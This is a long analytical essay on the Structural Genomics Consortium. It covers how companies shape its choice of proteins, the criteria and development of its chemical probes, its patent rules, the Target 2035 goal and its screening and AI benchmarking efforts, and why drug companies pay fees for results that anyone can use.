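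Companies have influenced the SGC's broader research as well as its choice of individual proteins. Its work on chemical probes grew after GSK agreed in 2009 to make them with the consortium for epigenetic targets, proteins that help control which genes are active. In 2014 Edwards again credited GSK's leadership, this time for a coming project on kinases, a family of proteins. But by Edwards's account, the SGC's scientists already wanted to make inhibitors in 2004, when their funding covered only structures. They justified building up their chemistry by arguing, correctly, that small molecules would help proteins form crystals.

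de Vrueh and Crommelin (2017), in *Reflections on the Future of Pharmaceutical Public-Private Partnerships*, defend this kind of partnership in general. They accept that industry funding of clinical research is strongly associated with results that favour industry, but think that the influence on basic research will be limited. Drug companies depend unusually heavily on basic science, they argue, and academics work with industry for reasons beyond money. They also cite studies in which working with industry neither reduced universities' research output nor pushed it towards applied work. These points are more relevant to biased findings than to the choice of subject. A perfectly honest structure can still be of a protein that one company wanted and few patients needed. One of the authors also worked for Lygature, a Dutch organisation that manages such partnerships.

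The list itself is better evidence. In 2008 one protein in six on it came from a parasite, and drug companies rarely expect to make their money from tropical diseases such as malaria. This suggests that the SGC's charitable and public funders also influenced the choice of proteins, although Murdy does not report who asked for those from parasites. Edwards also told Donner that the SGC spent most of its time on proteins that the ordinary grant system neglected. If so, public money went to subjects that academic committees would probably have passed over, which is hard to describe as industry taking over their agenda. But he was defending his own organisation and gave no figures. RAND Europe concluded that the mix of public and private money kept the SGC innovative in the structures it studied, but the SGC had commissioned that evaluation, which relied partly on interviews with its scientists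 and funders.

Another reply is that everyone can use the results, whoever asked for them. This answers the complaint that companies get private benefits from public money, at least as far as the results go, but not the complaint about priorities, because money spent on one protein can't be spent on another.

Edwards thought that respected public funders had eased academics' suspicions. That reassurance was stronger in 2014 than it is now. In 2026 the SGC still received money for some projects from the US National Institutes of Health, the Gates Foundation and other public and charitable bodies, but none of them had a named representative on its board. They can still attach conditions to their grants or stop funding the SGC.

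The criticism is difficult to test because the SGC keeps secret who nominated each protein. It has good reason to hide nominators' names from rival companies, but this also prevents taxpayers from knowing how many proteins were included because a company wanted them. The Oxford form had already solved most of this problem. If the SGC published each protein that its members nominated, with a label showing only whether the request came from a company, a charity or a public body, outsiders could measure industry's share of the agenda. With enough companies in the consortium, rivals would learn little from the label.

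## How chemical probes are made, tested and given away

A protein's structure shows a chemist where a molecule might fit, but not what happens in a cell when the protein stops working, which a company needs to know before it pays for a drug project. Researchers can test this by deleting the protein's gene, but that removes the whole protein, and many proteins have several parts that do different jobs. A chemical probe can block a single part. It also acts quickly, and researchers can vary the dose or remove it.

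*Open access chemical probes for epigenetic targets* (Brown and Müller, 2015) describes a case involving BRG1, a protein that helps cells open up tightly packed DNA and that some leukaemia cells need in order to survive. One part of BRG1, the bromodomain, attaches to the packed DNA, and another part supplies the energy to move it. The probe PFI-3 blocks only the bromodomain, and the first cancer cells treated with it kept growing. Other experiments showed that leukaemia cells depend on the part that supplies the energy. Deleting the gene would have shown that the cells need BRG1, but not which part they need.

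### Why a poor probe misleads

Such a result is useful only if the probe blocks what its supplier claims and little else. The compound DZNEP fails this test. Suppliers have sold it as a specific inhibitor of EZH2, an enzyme that attaches methyl groups (small chemical tags) to histones, the proteins that DNA winds around. These tags switch off nearby genes, and several cancers have too much EZH2. But DZNEP was first known as an inhibitor of a different enzyme, SAH hydrolase, and the experiments that linked it to EZH2 in 2007 used about a million times the concentration needed to block SAH hydrolase.

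Methyltransferases are enzymes that attach methyl groups. Each reaction leaves behind a molecule of SAH, which SAH hydrolase clears away. According to *PRC2*, a review of EZH2 and its partner proteins in a muscle cancer, DZNEP seems to inhibit methyltransferases in general by letting SAH build up. In *Targeting 20,000 proteins by 2035*, an article from the American Society for Biochemistry and Molecular Biology, Cheryl Arrowsmith, the chief scientist of the SGC's Toronto laboratory, said more bluntly that DZNEP "inhibits everything."

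DZNEP kills breast, colorectal and prostate cancer cells, but this doesn't show that the tumours depend on EZH2, because the cells may have died when some other methyltransferase stopped working. If a researcher reports that they do anyway, other groups may build on the report and a company may start looking for a drug. The tumours may still depend on EZH2, and more selective EZH2 inhibitors did later enter clinical trials against cancer.

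Arrowsmith complained that she still saw papers based on DZNEP years after its faults became known. A recent study of kidney cells, *Advanced Glycation End Products Mediate Epigenetic Alteration of H3K27me3*, calls DZNEP an EZH2 inhibitor, though it also mentions SAH hydrolase and describes the effect on EZH2 as indirect. The study cites earlier work in which DZNEP reduced methylation at the site that EZH2 tags but not at another site, which is weak evidence of selectivity because cells have many other methylation sites.

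Better tools exist, including GSK343, which GSK made and released through the SGC. According to the Structural Genomics Consortium's *GSK343 A potent, selective inhibitor of EZH2 with cellular activity*, it halves EZH2's activity at 4 nanomolar (billionths of a mole per litre). The less of a molecule this takes, the stronger the molecule is. Halving the activity of EZH1, a close relative, takes 60 times as much, and for other enzymes that methylate histones it takes more than 1,000 times as much. In one line of living cells, less than 200 nanomolar halved the methylation that EZH2 causes. The kidney study, by comparison, used 5,000 nanomolar of DZNEP.

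### The acceptance criteria

The SGC calls a molecule a chemical probe only if it passes a set of numerical tests. The thresholds for strength, selectivity and effect in cells come from Brown and Müller, and the threshold for the control compound comes from SGC Frankfurt's *Donated Chemical Probes* (2021).

| Test | Threshold | Reason for it |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of binding | Below 100 nanomolar | A weak molecule needs a high dose, which makes side effects on other proteins likelier |
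| Selectivity | More than 30 times stronger on the target than on related proteins | Related proteins often have similar pockets |
| Effect in living cells | Below 1,000 nanomolar (1 micromolar) | Some molecules work in a test tube but cannot get into a cell |
| Inactive control | A close chemical relative at least 100 times weaker on the target | Differences between probe and control point to the target |

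SGC scientists also test each probe against a wide range of other proteins and exclude molecules with chemical groups known to give false results in many kinds of test. SGC-UNC's *Chemical Probes*, from the consortium's laboratory at the University of North Carolina, adds that the probe must be publicly available without restrictions on use. The SGC's three numerical thresholds also appear as consensus criteria in *The era of high-quality chemical probes*.

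A thirtyfold margin gives less protection as the dose rises. In the simplest model of binding, a molecule at concentration C occupies a fraction C/(C + K) of a protein, where K is the concentration at which it occupies half. A probe that barely qualifies might have a K of 100 nanomolar for its target and 3,000 for the nearest relative. At a dose of 100 nanomolar it occupies half of the target and 3 per cent of the relative. At 1,000 nanomolar it occupies 91 per cent of the target and 25 per cent of the relative, and at 10,000 it occupies 99 and 77 per cent. At the highest dose the probe is blocking both proteins, so the researcher can't tell which one caused the effect.

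Two of the SGC's probes for the protein CBP also bind weakly to the BET proteins, another family with bromodomains. Brown and Müller advise against using these probes much above 2,000 nanomolar, because at high doses the effects of blocking BET proteins mask those of blocking CBP.

The control guards against unknown side effects. Ideally it has almost the same structure as the probe and binds to the same unintended proteins, but barely binds to the target. UNC1999, a probe for EZH2, has a similar but much weaker control, UNC2400. Over eight days UNC1999 strongly suppressed the growth of lymphoma cells with a mutant form of EZH2, while UNC2400 did not. If both compounds had suppressed growth, the cause would probably have been something other than EZH2.

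The criteria exclude some molecules. GSK-J1, which inhibits enzymes that remove methyl groups, is only 15 times stronger on its targets than on a related enzyme, so Brown and Müller don't count it as a true probe, although they report useful work with a modified version. EUbOPEN, a European project in which the SGC takes part, relaxes one criterion. Its *Chemical probes* allows concentrations of up to 10,000 nanomolar in cells for targets with shallow binding sites, where a small molecule has little to hold on to.

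A molecule can also pass the tests and still need careful use. One probe made by Takeda and the SGC blocks the kinases LIMK1 and LIMK2 in cells at 82 and 52 nanomolar, according to the SGC, but it acts on another kinase, RIPK1, at 6 nanomolar. Anyone who uses it to study LIMK therefore has to rule out effects from RIPK1. The SGC publishes the RIPK1 figure, so users can find the problem before they draw a conclusion, but not all of them will check. *Systematic literature review reveals suboptimal use of chemical probes* reports that researchers often use even good probes poorly.

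### How the programme with GSK began

The Wellcome Trust's *International public-private partnership offers new paradigm for medicinal chemistry* (2008) announced the project to make probes with GSK on 18 December 2008. Edwards dated GSK's agreement to 2009, which was probably the project's first year of work. The trust gave £4.1 million over four years for probes against 25 epigenetic proteins. Most of these proteins control genes by adding, removing or recognising chemical tags on DNA and histones. The field was new and had few good tools. GSK had agreed to release early inhibitors, which drug companies had often withheld until a drug project ended.

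According to the University of Oxford's *Probes to kick-start drug discovery*, the SGC would make the proteins and solve their structures with the probes attached. GSK would assign eight chemists at its own sites and contribute compounds. A US government laboratory, the National Institutes of Health Chemical Genomics Center, would test its collection of 270,000 compounds against the proteins and pay for the tests. It had agreed to 20 screens at about £0.5 million each, a contribution of around £10 million, which is more than twice the Wellcome Trust's grant.

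Pfizer joined in 2010. By then, grants to the programme totalled US$15 million, according to the Structural Genomics Consortium's *Pfizer joins open access medicinal chemistry public-private collaboration*. Arrowsmith's slides (2011) listed eight chemists each from GSK, Pfizer and Novartis, and a larger goal of 40 probes in four years. Two academic groups, in Ontario and North Carolina, supplied another six posts.

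According to the slides, each company committed to release the finished "public probe", but not the other compounds. Chemists usually make many related compounds while developing a probe, and they learn which changes help. The company that helped make the probe keeps that experience, while rivals get only the probe and its data. This is a substantial private benefit from a project partly funded by public and charitable money, and it may be one reason companies were willing to assign their chemists.

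### From a protein to a released probe

Once the partners have picked a protein, SGC scientists make it in quantity and set up tests. *Donated chemical probes for open science* (Müller, Ackloo and colleagues, 2018) describes a typical series for a kinase. The first test measures whether a molecule reduces the protein's activity, and a second, using a different kind of reading, identifies molecules that only interfere with the measurement. Further tests measure a molecule's effects on related proteins and in living cells. If the protein will form crystals, the scientists solve its structure with a molecule attached and use that structure to design a better molecule.

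The work on DOT1L, a methyltransferase involved in some leukaemias, shows how a crystal structure can help chemists design a probe. Methyltransferases get their methyl groups from SAM, a molecule that resembles ATP, the fuel that kinases use. Chemists therefore tried kinase inhibitors on DOT1L and found one that worked weakly, at 18,000 nanomolar. A crystal structure showed that it occupied the pocket where SAM normally binds. The chemists added a side chain copied from SAH and replaced an iodine atom with bromine, which fits into a small hollow that other methyltransferases lack. The new molecule worked at 77 nanomolar, which made it about 230 times stronger. Meanwhile Epizyme, an American biotechnology company, published a DOT1L inhibitor with a different tail. Adding that tail to the brominated molecule produced the probe SGC0946.

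Each project repeats the cycle of designing, making and testing compounds many times. Müller and colleagues estimate that a probe takes one to two years and costs about €2 million to develop, and note that company chemists report similar experience.

Two committees then review the data. One consists of the consortium's partners, including scientists who did not work on the probe, and the other of academics from outside the SGC. After approval, the SGC shares the recipe for the probe with commercial suppliers and publishes the data. Brown and Müller reported that researchers used more than 6,000 samples in the four years to 2015. By then the programme included ten companies and had over 30 epigenetic probes.

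### Kinases and sets of imperfect compounds

Humans have about 500 to 700 kinases, depending on how one counts, and their pockets for ATP are so alike that selective inhibitors are hard to make. The SGC therefore combines probes with chemogenomic sets, which are collections of well-studied compounds that each block a few proteins. Suppose three compounds are not selective enough to qualify as probes. Compound A blocks kinases 1 and 2, B blocks 2 and 3, and C blocks 1 and 3. If A and B stop a tumour cell from growing but C doesn't, blocking kinase 2 is the likely cause.

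GSK supplied an early set in 2014, when, according to ASBMB, it made 367 previously published kinase inhibitors available to researchers. Its chemists screened the compounds against more than 260 human kinases, then worked out a simplified contract with the company's lawyers for sending them out. Some of those chemists later moved to the SGC, whose North Carolina laboratory now works on understudied kinases. By late 2024 the consortium had assembled chemogenomic libraries covering about 1,000 targets of various kinds. Chemogenomic compounds are cheaper to produce than probes, but researchers need more experiments to interpret the results.

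### One donated probe: AbbVie's A-485

Drug companies have many molecules that could serve as probes, left over from projects they stopped. In the donated-probe programme, seven companies (AbbVie, Bayer, Boehringer Ingelheim, Janssen, MSD, Pfizer and Takeda) each promised ten compounds, which they chose partly on the basis of intellectual property. Müller and colleagues valued the 70 promised probes at €140 million or more, which is 70 times the usual cost of making one. The companies had already spent most of this money for other reasons, so the figure is closer to what the public would have had to pay than to what the companies gave up.

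One of AbbVie's donations was A-485, a molecule that blocks the enzyme p300 and its close relative CBP. Both enzymes attach acetyl groups, another kind of chemical tag, to histones. A-485 had worked against several kinds of cancer cell in the laboratory. It blocks the part of the protein that attaches the tags, while the SGC's own CBP probes block the bromodomain, so researchers can use both to find out which part matters in a disease.

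AbbVie gave up control over who, competitors included, could experiment with A-485. It had already published a paper on A-485 in 2017, so little about the compound was still secret. Donors could also keep their patents. Arrowsmith told ASBMB that a released molecule might still be under patent, and a company that wanted to sell A-485 as a medicine would have to check.

The vetting let rival companies see each other's compounds. At a two-day meeting in Frankfurt in June 2017, scientists from eight companies examined the first 30 proposals and suggested improvements. The external panel then reviewed them. Both groups approved A-485 and its control compound. Many donated compounds needed more work, because a drug does not have to be as selective as a probe and companies seldom make a special control. Companies sometimes withdrew a candidate that needed too much more testing and offered another.

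A researcher who orders A-485 receives the compound and can get its control, the data on strength and selectivity, and advice on how to use it. The database includes details of the tests, such as how much ATP was present, so that others can repeat them. The partners also planned to test every donated probe and control against more than 500 kinases and over 100 other proteins that often cause side effects, but these tests came after release, so early users had less information than later ones. Researchers can get probes by accepting the SGC's online trust agreement or buying from a supplier. SGC Frankfurt has also offered free samples of probes together with their controls, which suppliers often don't want to stock because controls earn them little.

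### Patenting first or agreeing never to patent

Müller, Ackloo and colleagues (2021), in *Target 2035*, distinguish two ways of sharing a probe. A company or laboratory can decide in private whether to patent a molecule and then let others use it, or a company can license the SGC to distribute the compound and its data through the donated-probe programme. Boehringer Ingelheim also sends out some of its compounds free through its website, opnMe. Bayer's *Our Program* offers academic laboratories probes that they can use without restriction to study disease.

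The SGC has all partners on its own probes accept the no-patent rule before they start, so chemists at several institutions can exchange unfinished molecules without negotiating who will own them. A company that plans to patent a molecule has a reason to keep it private until it has filed.

For an academic who only wants to do an experiment, the two kinds of probe are much the same. They differ if the experiment suggests a medicine, because the donor of a probe may own a patent on it and can refuse a commercial licence. Müller and colleagues (2018) cite their earlier study of nuclear hormone receptors, another protein family, which found that legal conditions on a compound significantly reduced how often researchers used it. This finding supports simple terms, which the donated probes also have, more than a ban on patents.

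The Structural Genomics Consortium (SGC) lets donors of chemical probes keep their patents, which has brought in molecules it would otherwise have had to make itself. By June 2026 it counted over 140 donated probes from companies and academics. Many of these would probably not have been donated if the SGC had insisted that donors abandon their patents. Its rule on patents is stricter for new work, where there is no existing owner to persuade.

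### Target 2035

Edwards and his colleagues reviewed the literature about ten years after the Human Genome Project and found that most research still concerned proteins that had been popular before. A few obscure proteins had become popular in the meantime, and Edwards told ASBMB that in almost every case somebody had made a strong and selective inhibitor. He concluded that making tools for neglected proteins would draw researchers to them. The inhibitors may not fully explain why those proteins became popular, because chemists are also more likely to make an inhibitor for a protein that already looks promising.

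Target 2035 applies this idea to nearly every human protein. The SGC and its allies launched it in 2019 as an informal federation of scientists from companies, universities and governments. In 2021 their goal was to produce a chemical probe, a chemogenomic set or a biological tool such as an antibody for each of these proteins by 2035. Müller and colleagues estimated that year that about 35 per cent of human proteins remained uncharacterised and that drug discovery had succeeded with less than 5 per cent. In the first phase, due to end in 2024, the organisers planned to collect existing compounds, make new probes for the easier proteins and build shared databases and laboratories.

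They also planned to spread the chemistry among many people. Under the SGC's Open Chemistry Networks, students and other volunteers make variants of a weak binder for the network to test. An undergraduate class might make simple changes and a doctoral student harder ones, with a company chemist as mentor. Participants work without patents and publish their results in successive versions of an online paper.

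The date was not based on a calculation. Arrowsmith said Edwards had "pulled that out of a hat somewhere", and Edwards called it an aspirational goal.

### Finding binders in bulk

The present phase concentrates on the first step in making a probe, finding any molecule that binds to the target protein. Conventional screens need a test designed for each protein, which is hard to do when the protein's function is unknown. The SGC now relies on two methods that detect binding directly.

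In affinity selection mass spectrometry (AS-MS), scientists mix a protein with a pool of compounds, remove those that don't stick to it, and weigh the rest in a mass spectrometer. They know the mass of each compound in the pool, so they can identify the ones that bound. The SGC's version also separates mirror-image forms of a molecule. A protein that holds one form much more tightly than the other probably has a specific pocket for it. In the talk *Expanding the Druggable Proteome*, Knapp (2024), a chemist at the SGC's Frankfurt laboratory, reported that one form of a molecule bound to the protein DDB1 at 13 micromolar (13,000 nanomolar) and its mirror image at 85 micromolar.

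Knapp said the screen could test about 400 proteins a year against 15,000 compounds. An early set contained 31 proteins, half of them ranked as hard to bind. Screening produced 81 possible binders for 19 proteins, and a separate method confirmed 25 binders for 10 of those proteins. In another tally, of 36 proteins, Knapp reported confirmed binders for eight new targets and none for 25, while three still awaited tests. That is a respectable start, especially for proteins without known binders, but the molecules were weak. The strongest in the second tally bound at around 2 micromolar, 20 times too weak for a probe, and others bound at up to 56 micromolar.

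DNA-encoded libraries (DEL) allow much larger screens. Chemists build each molecule in steps and attach a short piece of DNA at every step, so the finished molecule carries a barcode that records how it was made. They mix billions of these molecules with the protein in one tube, wash away whatever doesn't bind and read the barcodes of what remains. They then have to remake the promising molecules without the DNA, because the tag can affect binding.

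Machine learning can shorten this last stage. For the protein DCAF1, the partners screened 114 billion DNA-tagged compounds and trained a model on the results. The model selected 33 compounds from a commercial catalogue, so the scientists didn't have to make them. One bound at 11.5 micromolar. Chemists improved its binding to 490 nanomolar and then to 38 nanomolar, well within the probe threshold. For another protein, WDR5, a molecule found in the same way bound at 16 micromolar, and chemists developed it into a complete probe, LH168, with a control. WDR5 already had a good probe from a conventional screen of 20,000 compounds, so LH168 helps researchers check earlier findings but doesn't provide a tool for a protein that lacked one.

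### AIRCHECK and tests of the models

AIRCHECK holds the data from these screens. The SGC describes it as a "Protein Data Bank for ligands" (molecules that bind to proteins), after the public archive of protein structures. By Knapp's account in November 2024, it held 2 terabytes of compressed data on proteins and small molecules, or 50 terabytes uncompressed, and had room for over 300. The datasets record which molecules bound and which did not. Journals seldom publish the failures, but a machine-learning model needs them to learn to tell the two groups apart. The platform also documents how each experiment was done. Its sister network, MAINFRAME, gives machine-learning researchers free membership and curated data for testing their models.

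The protein archive is an encouraging precedent. DeepMind trained AlphaFold on it to predict protein structures. CASP, a regular contest that compared predictions with unpublished structures, showed how well AlphaFold worked. The SGC modelled CACHE, one of its benchmarking challenges, on CASP. In CACHE, teams propose molecules, and laboratories order and test them.

The first CACHE contest targeted part of LRRK2, the protein whose gene is most commonly mutated in inherited Parkinson's disease. Existing drug candidates act on its kinase part, but the organisers chose a different part. Twenty-three teams proposed more than 2,000 compounds. Fewer than 1 per cent bound, at strengths between 20 and 70 micromolar, so even the strongest were about 200 times too weak for a probe. The teams used many approaches, from physical simulation to generative AI, but they had applied by February 2022, and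 newer models may do considerably better. The result at least shows why the contests need laboratory tests, since every team presumably had confidence in the compounds it proposed.

### Whether 2035 is within reach

After about seventeen years there are roughly 340 probes, more than 200 from the SGC and 140 donated. If each acted on a different protein, they would cover less than 2 per cent of human proteins. Other laboratories have made probes too, but the Chemical Probes Portal, a public site where experts rate such compounds, listed only about 300 targets in 2021, and it lists some compounds as warnings.

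Faster screening does not remove the cost of turning binders into probes. The SGC plans to screen 2,000 proteins in five years, which would yield confirmed binders for perhaps 440 to 650 of them if the AS-MS success rates held. Making a probe for each of these proteins at €2 million apiece would cost about €0.9 billion to €1.3 billion. Knapp put the SGC's total funding since 2004 at over €450 million. Making probes for half of all human proteins at €2 million each would cost about €20 billion.

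The SGC seems to have lowered its goal slightly. In 2021 the federation wrote of the entire set of human proteins, but in June 2026 the SGC described the goal as "pharmacological modulators" for most of them. A modulator can be a chemogenomic compound that would fail the probe criteria, so coverage might grow much faster than the number of probes. Even so, covering more than 10,000 proteins in nine years would far exceed anything the consortium has done.

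The 2035 target could be realistic only if chemistry became much cheaper, and the successes with DCAF1 and WDR5 do not yet show that it has. Each project began with a DNA-encoded screen of the protein itself, and chemists still had to strengthen the first molecule several hundredfold. A model that could predict strong binders for a protein nobody had screened would make the target more plausible, and AIRCHECK exists partly to help people build one. Until someone shows that such a model works on neglected proteins, making probes for most of them by 2035 looks unrealistic. Derek Lowe, a chemist who writes about the drug industry, thought the project would be worthwhile even if it never finished. That is a fair judgement, because each good probe is useful on its own.

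## Why companies pay for results that anyone can use

The Structural Genomics Consortium charges a full member €5 million over five years. A company that wants to work on only one part of the research, such as computational methods or laboratory technology, can become a technology partner for €2 million over the same period. Neither payment gives a company extra rights to the published results. A company that pays nothing can download the same structures, order the same probes and patent what it builds on them, so the managers who approve the fee must expect something else in return.

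### The size of the fee

A full member pays €1 million a year. GSK paid £1 million a year in 2003, when a pound was worth well over a euro, so the fee has fallen even before adjusting for inflation. The sum is modest for a large drug company. Five years of fees equal the cost of two and a half chemical probes, at the €2 million each that Müller and colleagues estimated. The SGC doesn't let universities take overheads (their charge for buildings and administration) out of its grants, so more of each fee reaches the laboratory and the universities have to cover the overheads from other funds.

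The SGC has nine drug companies among its current members. If all nine pay in full, they contribute €9 million a year. Knapp's total of more than €450 million in funding since 2004 averages roughly €22 million a year, so the nine fees would cover about 40 per cent of that.

### Who has paid

GSK was the only drug company in the consortium at its launch. Novartis and the American company Merck & Co. joined later, and the consortium's slides from July 2010 list Merck as a funder. By the 2011 renewal, Merck had left, and Eli Lilly and Pfizer had joined. Lilly, Pfizer, GSK, the Novartis Research Foundation, the Wellcome Trust and two Canadian public bodies committed US$48.9 million for four years, according to Manufacturing Chemist's *SGC provides funding of US$49m to support drug discovery*. Most of this money came from private sources, according to Wood's University of Oxford article *Boost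 for drug discovery*.

The four companies also promised more than $9 million of help in kind, mostly the work of medicinal chemists, or about $2.3 million each if shared equally. Chas Bountra, the chief scientist of the SGC's Oxford laboratory, said in SCI's *Affordable drugs, faster* that companies opened their compound collections to the consortium and lent it their screening facilities, tests and chemistry expertise. Edwards told Donner that access to the companies' medicinal chemists was "priceless".

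The phase that began with US$48.9 million grew to about $160 million, according to the Canadian newsletter Research Money. (The figure is probably in Canadian dollars, which were worth about the same as American ones in 2011.) Some of the growth came from companies that joined midway, bringing the number of companies to nine by 2014, and grants for particular projects probably account for much of the rest. Singer (2014) reported for the University of Toronto, in *Uncovering the Mysteries of the Human Genome for the World to Use*, that the nine were among the world's top dozen drug companies and had together invested nearly $100 million.

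The SGC expected about $150 million for its fourth phase, which began in 2015. The Canadian Institutes of Health Research had withdrawn after the first decade, although scientists affiliated with the SGC still won its grants. According to the newsletter, the largest new sum was £42 million from the Innovative Medicines Initiative, a partnership between the European Union and the drug industry. The money funded ULTRA-DD, a project to find and test new drug targets in cells from patients with inflammatory and autoimmune diseases.

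The group of companies funding the SGC changed considerably over the years. The last row of this table lists the companies with people on the SGC's board, so it may leave out some paying members.

| Time | Drug companies and other firms |
|---|---|
| 2003 | GSK |
| 2011 | GSK, Novartis, Eli Lilly, Pfizer |
| 2020–2025 | AbbVie, Bayer, Boehringer Ingelheim, Genentech, Janssen, Merck KGaA, Merck & Co., Pfizer, Takeda |
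| June 2026 (board) | Amgen, AstraZeneca, Bristol Myers Squibb, Chemspace, Janssen, Novo Nordisk, Nuvisan, Pfizer |

Only Pfizer appears in every row after the first. GSK, which helped found the SGC and led its first probe project, had left by the fifth phase. Merck & Co. left and came back. Of the nine companies in the fifth phase, only Janssen and Pfizer had people on the board in June 2026. Many companies seem to have found membership worth the price, but very few for long.

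### Why Sweden and Oxford dropped out

The consortium's laboratories have come and gone too. It opened one in Stockholm with Swedish money. The Swedish Foundation for Strategic Research gave SEK 39 million for 2004 to 2009, according to its *SCG-Stockholm*. Vinnova, the Swedish government's innovation agency, added SEK 18 million for December 2004 to December 2007, according to its *Structural Genomics Consortium (SGC)*. The Knut and Alice Wallenberg Foundation also contributed, according to Bionity's *Structural Genomics Consortium research centre established at Karolinska Institutet* (2005), and the laboratory promised at least 50 structures.

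The SGC's slides still included Stockholm in July 2010, but the 2011 renewal covered only Oxford and Toronto. The foundation's grant had run out at the end of 2009, and Vinnova's two years earlier. Most likely, Stockholm was left out because nobody in Sweden replaced the money.

Sweden rejoined the SGC in 2014. In the middle of that year, Michael Sundström, formerly the SGC's chief scientist in Oxford, became scientific director of a Karolinska laboratory, according to Karolinska Institutet's *michael sundstrom team*. The laboratory's current status is unclear. The Structural Genomics Consortium (2026) left Sweden out of its list of countries in June, but its *SGC Karolinska* page still describes the laboratory as working on inflammation. If the laboratory has closed, it did so after November 2023, when UIDP still listed Karolinska among the SGC's universities.

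Oxford's departure mattered more because it was one of the two original sites and was due to receive about £13.5 million of the almost £31 million raised in 2011. In 2020 the university merged its SGC teams with its Target Discovery Institute to form the Centre for Medicines Discovery. It wanted to bring together the drug discovery work of one large clinical department, and it cites the Covid-19 pandemic as proof that combining teams works. By March 2023 the whole centre was in one building. The SGC's current list of laboratories does not include Oxford, and its only British site is University College London.

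The no-patent rule may have played a part in the change, although the centre's account doesn't suggest a dispute over money or patents. The new centre wants to take drug leads to the clinic and lists commercialisation among its activities, while the SGC's policy forbids its scientists to patent their results, even in projects the SGC doesn't fund. A centre under that policy might struggle to find a company to develop its drugs. The two organisations still work together. *Toward target 2035* (Tredup, Ackloo and colleagues, 2024), a paper on the EUbOPEN project, lists Oxford co-authors under the new centre's name.

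### The free-rider problem

A free rider is someone who uses a shared good without paying for it. Suppose ten companies would all be better off if they all paid for a set of public protein structures. Each would do better still if the other nine paid, because it would get the structures and keep its money. If all ten reason this way, none pays and the structures never appear. Drug companies raised a version of this problem with Edwards, complaining that a donation to the public good would only help their competitors. He told Donner there was "some truth" in the complaint.

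His answer is that a company can spend a dollar on its own research and get a dollar's worth, or spend it through the SGC and get ten dollars' worth or more from the consortium and its network of outside laboratories. The ratio is believable, since a member pays €1 million a year towards a budget that has averaged about €22 million. It is a good argument against doing the same work alone, but it can't explain why anyone joins, because companies outside the SGC get the same results for nothing.

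A company's fee buys only the research that would not happen without it. One fee is less than 5 per cent of an average year's budget. If one company stopped paying and the others continued, it would lose fewer than one result in twenty, and many of those would concern proteins it had no interest in. Matching money from governments makes paying slightly more worthwhile. Edwards told Research Money that some governments put in $2 for every dollar from industry, in which case a company's dollar leads to $3 of research.

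A company has more reason to pay if its refusal would stop the whole project, because it can't free ride on results that are never produced. GSK may have been in that position in 2003. The other companies had dropped out, and the charitable and public funders might not have gone ahead with a partnership that no drug company would join. A company thinking of joining the SGC today doesn't have this reason, because the consortium already exists.

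### What only members get

A full member can nominate proteins, work with SGC scientists on probes, place its own staff in the laboratories and see new screening results before the public does.

Early access for funders is a recent benefit. When the SGC had laboratories in Oxford, Toronto and Stockholm, it published each structure without delay and gave its funders no priority, according to an announcement on idw, a German science news service. GSK and Novartis paid anyway, so early access can't be essential.

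Outsiders can now get some of these benefits free, because the SGC screens proteins they send in. A company that only wants to find a molecule that binds to one protein could make the protein and send it to the SGC instead of paying the €5 million. But the SGC would have to select the protein, and would learn of the company's interest in it. The company would also have to do any later chemistry itself or find a partner.

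Technology partners pay less and get access to the SGC's proteins and expertise, joint projects in their own field, and contact with the drug companies in the network. A firm that sells prediction software may have no protein to nominate, but it needs customers, and several of the most likely ones are already members.

### When joining is worth the money

These benefits combine into a simple condition. A company gains by joining if

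Δp × V + B > F

Here Δp is the rise in the chance that the SGC will study the company's protein if the company joins, V is what a public result on that protein is worth to the company, B is the value of the other private benefits, and F is the fee. A company with several proteins adds up Δp × V for each of them.

The figures in this table are invented for illustration. They assume that the fee is €5 million and that a public result on one protein is worth €1 million to the company, mainly because its own scientists no longer have to do the work.

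| Invented company | Proteins | Chance of study, outside → inside | Gain from targets | Other benefits | Total | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large firm, neglected proteins | 10 | 10% → 40% | €3.0m | €2.5m | €5.5m | Join |
| Large firm, proteins that rivals also want | 10 | 30% → 40% | €1.0m | €2.5m | €3.5m | Stay out |
| Small firm, neglected proteins | 2 | 10% → 40% | €0.6m | €1.0m | €1.6m | Stay out |

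For the large firm with neglected proteins, joining is only slightly better than waiting. If rivals want the same proteins, the firm can expect them to get the work done, so it waits. But the 30 per cent chance that the work gets done without it depends on those rivals paying. If they left, the chance would fall towards 10 per cent and joining would make sense again. The SGC can therefore survive with some companies paying and others waiting.

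Secrecy makes waiting riskier, because a firm outside the consortium doesn't know which proteins its rivals have nominated. It can't tell whether its chance of getting the one it wants without joining is 30 per cent or 10. Mediated revealing, which Perkmann and Schildt described as a way to protect the companies that take part, probably also discourages free riders. The effect is likely weaker for fashionable proteins, because outsiders can guess that someone has nominated them.

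Adding $2.3 million of chemists' time to the fee, as in 2011, would tip the large firm towards staying out, unless its chemists learned enough from the work to make up for it. A public result may also be worth less than a company's interest in the protein suggests. *When does open University-Industry collaboration deliver value for firms?* (Conradsen, Kristensen and colleagues, 2026) reports on a panel held that May, where Kristian Strømgaard of the University of Copenhagen said that companies tend to take a project out of the open if it really excites them. The projects they leave open are often of medium priority, he said, and their engagement can decline. This would help explain why so few companies have stayed in the SGC for long.

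Karina Fog of the drug company Lundbeck told the panel that better knowledge of a protein lets a company decide earlier whether to pursue it. This is a reason to value public results more highly, because a company that drops a bad target before hiring a team and running trials may save far more than the €1 million in the table.

Governments can free ride as well. Canadian taxpayers have paid for structures that companies all over the world use for free. A government that contributes gets a local laboratory in return. Sweden's grants went to Karolinska, and the São Paulo state research foundation, one of the SGC's funders in 2026, has a laboratory in Campinas. Even the Wellcome Trust had a local interest. Edwards told Donner that it was helping to build a synchrotron, a machine that uses intense X-rays to reveal the structures of crystals, and wanted research to grow up around it. A government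 that stops paying may lose its laboratory but can still use the results, so regional money is an unreliable source of funding.

### What investors told RAND Europe

The fullest evidence on why funders pay comes from an evaluation that the SGC commissioned from RAND Europe, a research institute, and Canada's Institute on Governance. For the evaluation, published in 2014, Molly Morgan Jones and her colleagues reviewed the literature, surveyed the SGC's scientists, and interviewed its researchers, its past and present funders, and people outside it.

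Investors told RAND Europe that they valued the SGC's research because it was reliable and other laboratories could reproduce it. Many saw the consortium as a way to reduce the risk of entering new areas of science, and many people cited its speed and efficiency as a reason to invest. These are good reasons to want the SGC to exist, but they don't explain why a company would pay, since companies that don't pay can use the same reliable results. The collaborations between universities and companies are a better explanation, because members take part in them and outsiders mostly don't. These collaborations and the SGC's scientific expertise were the strengths that people mentioned most often.

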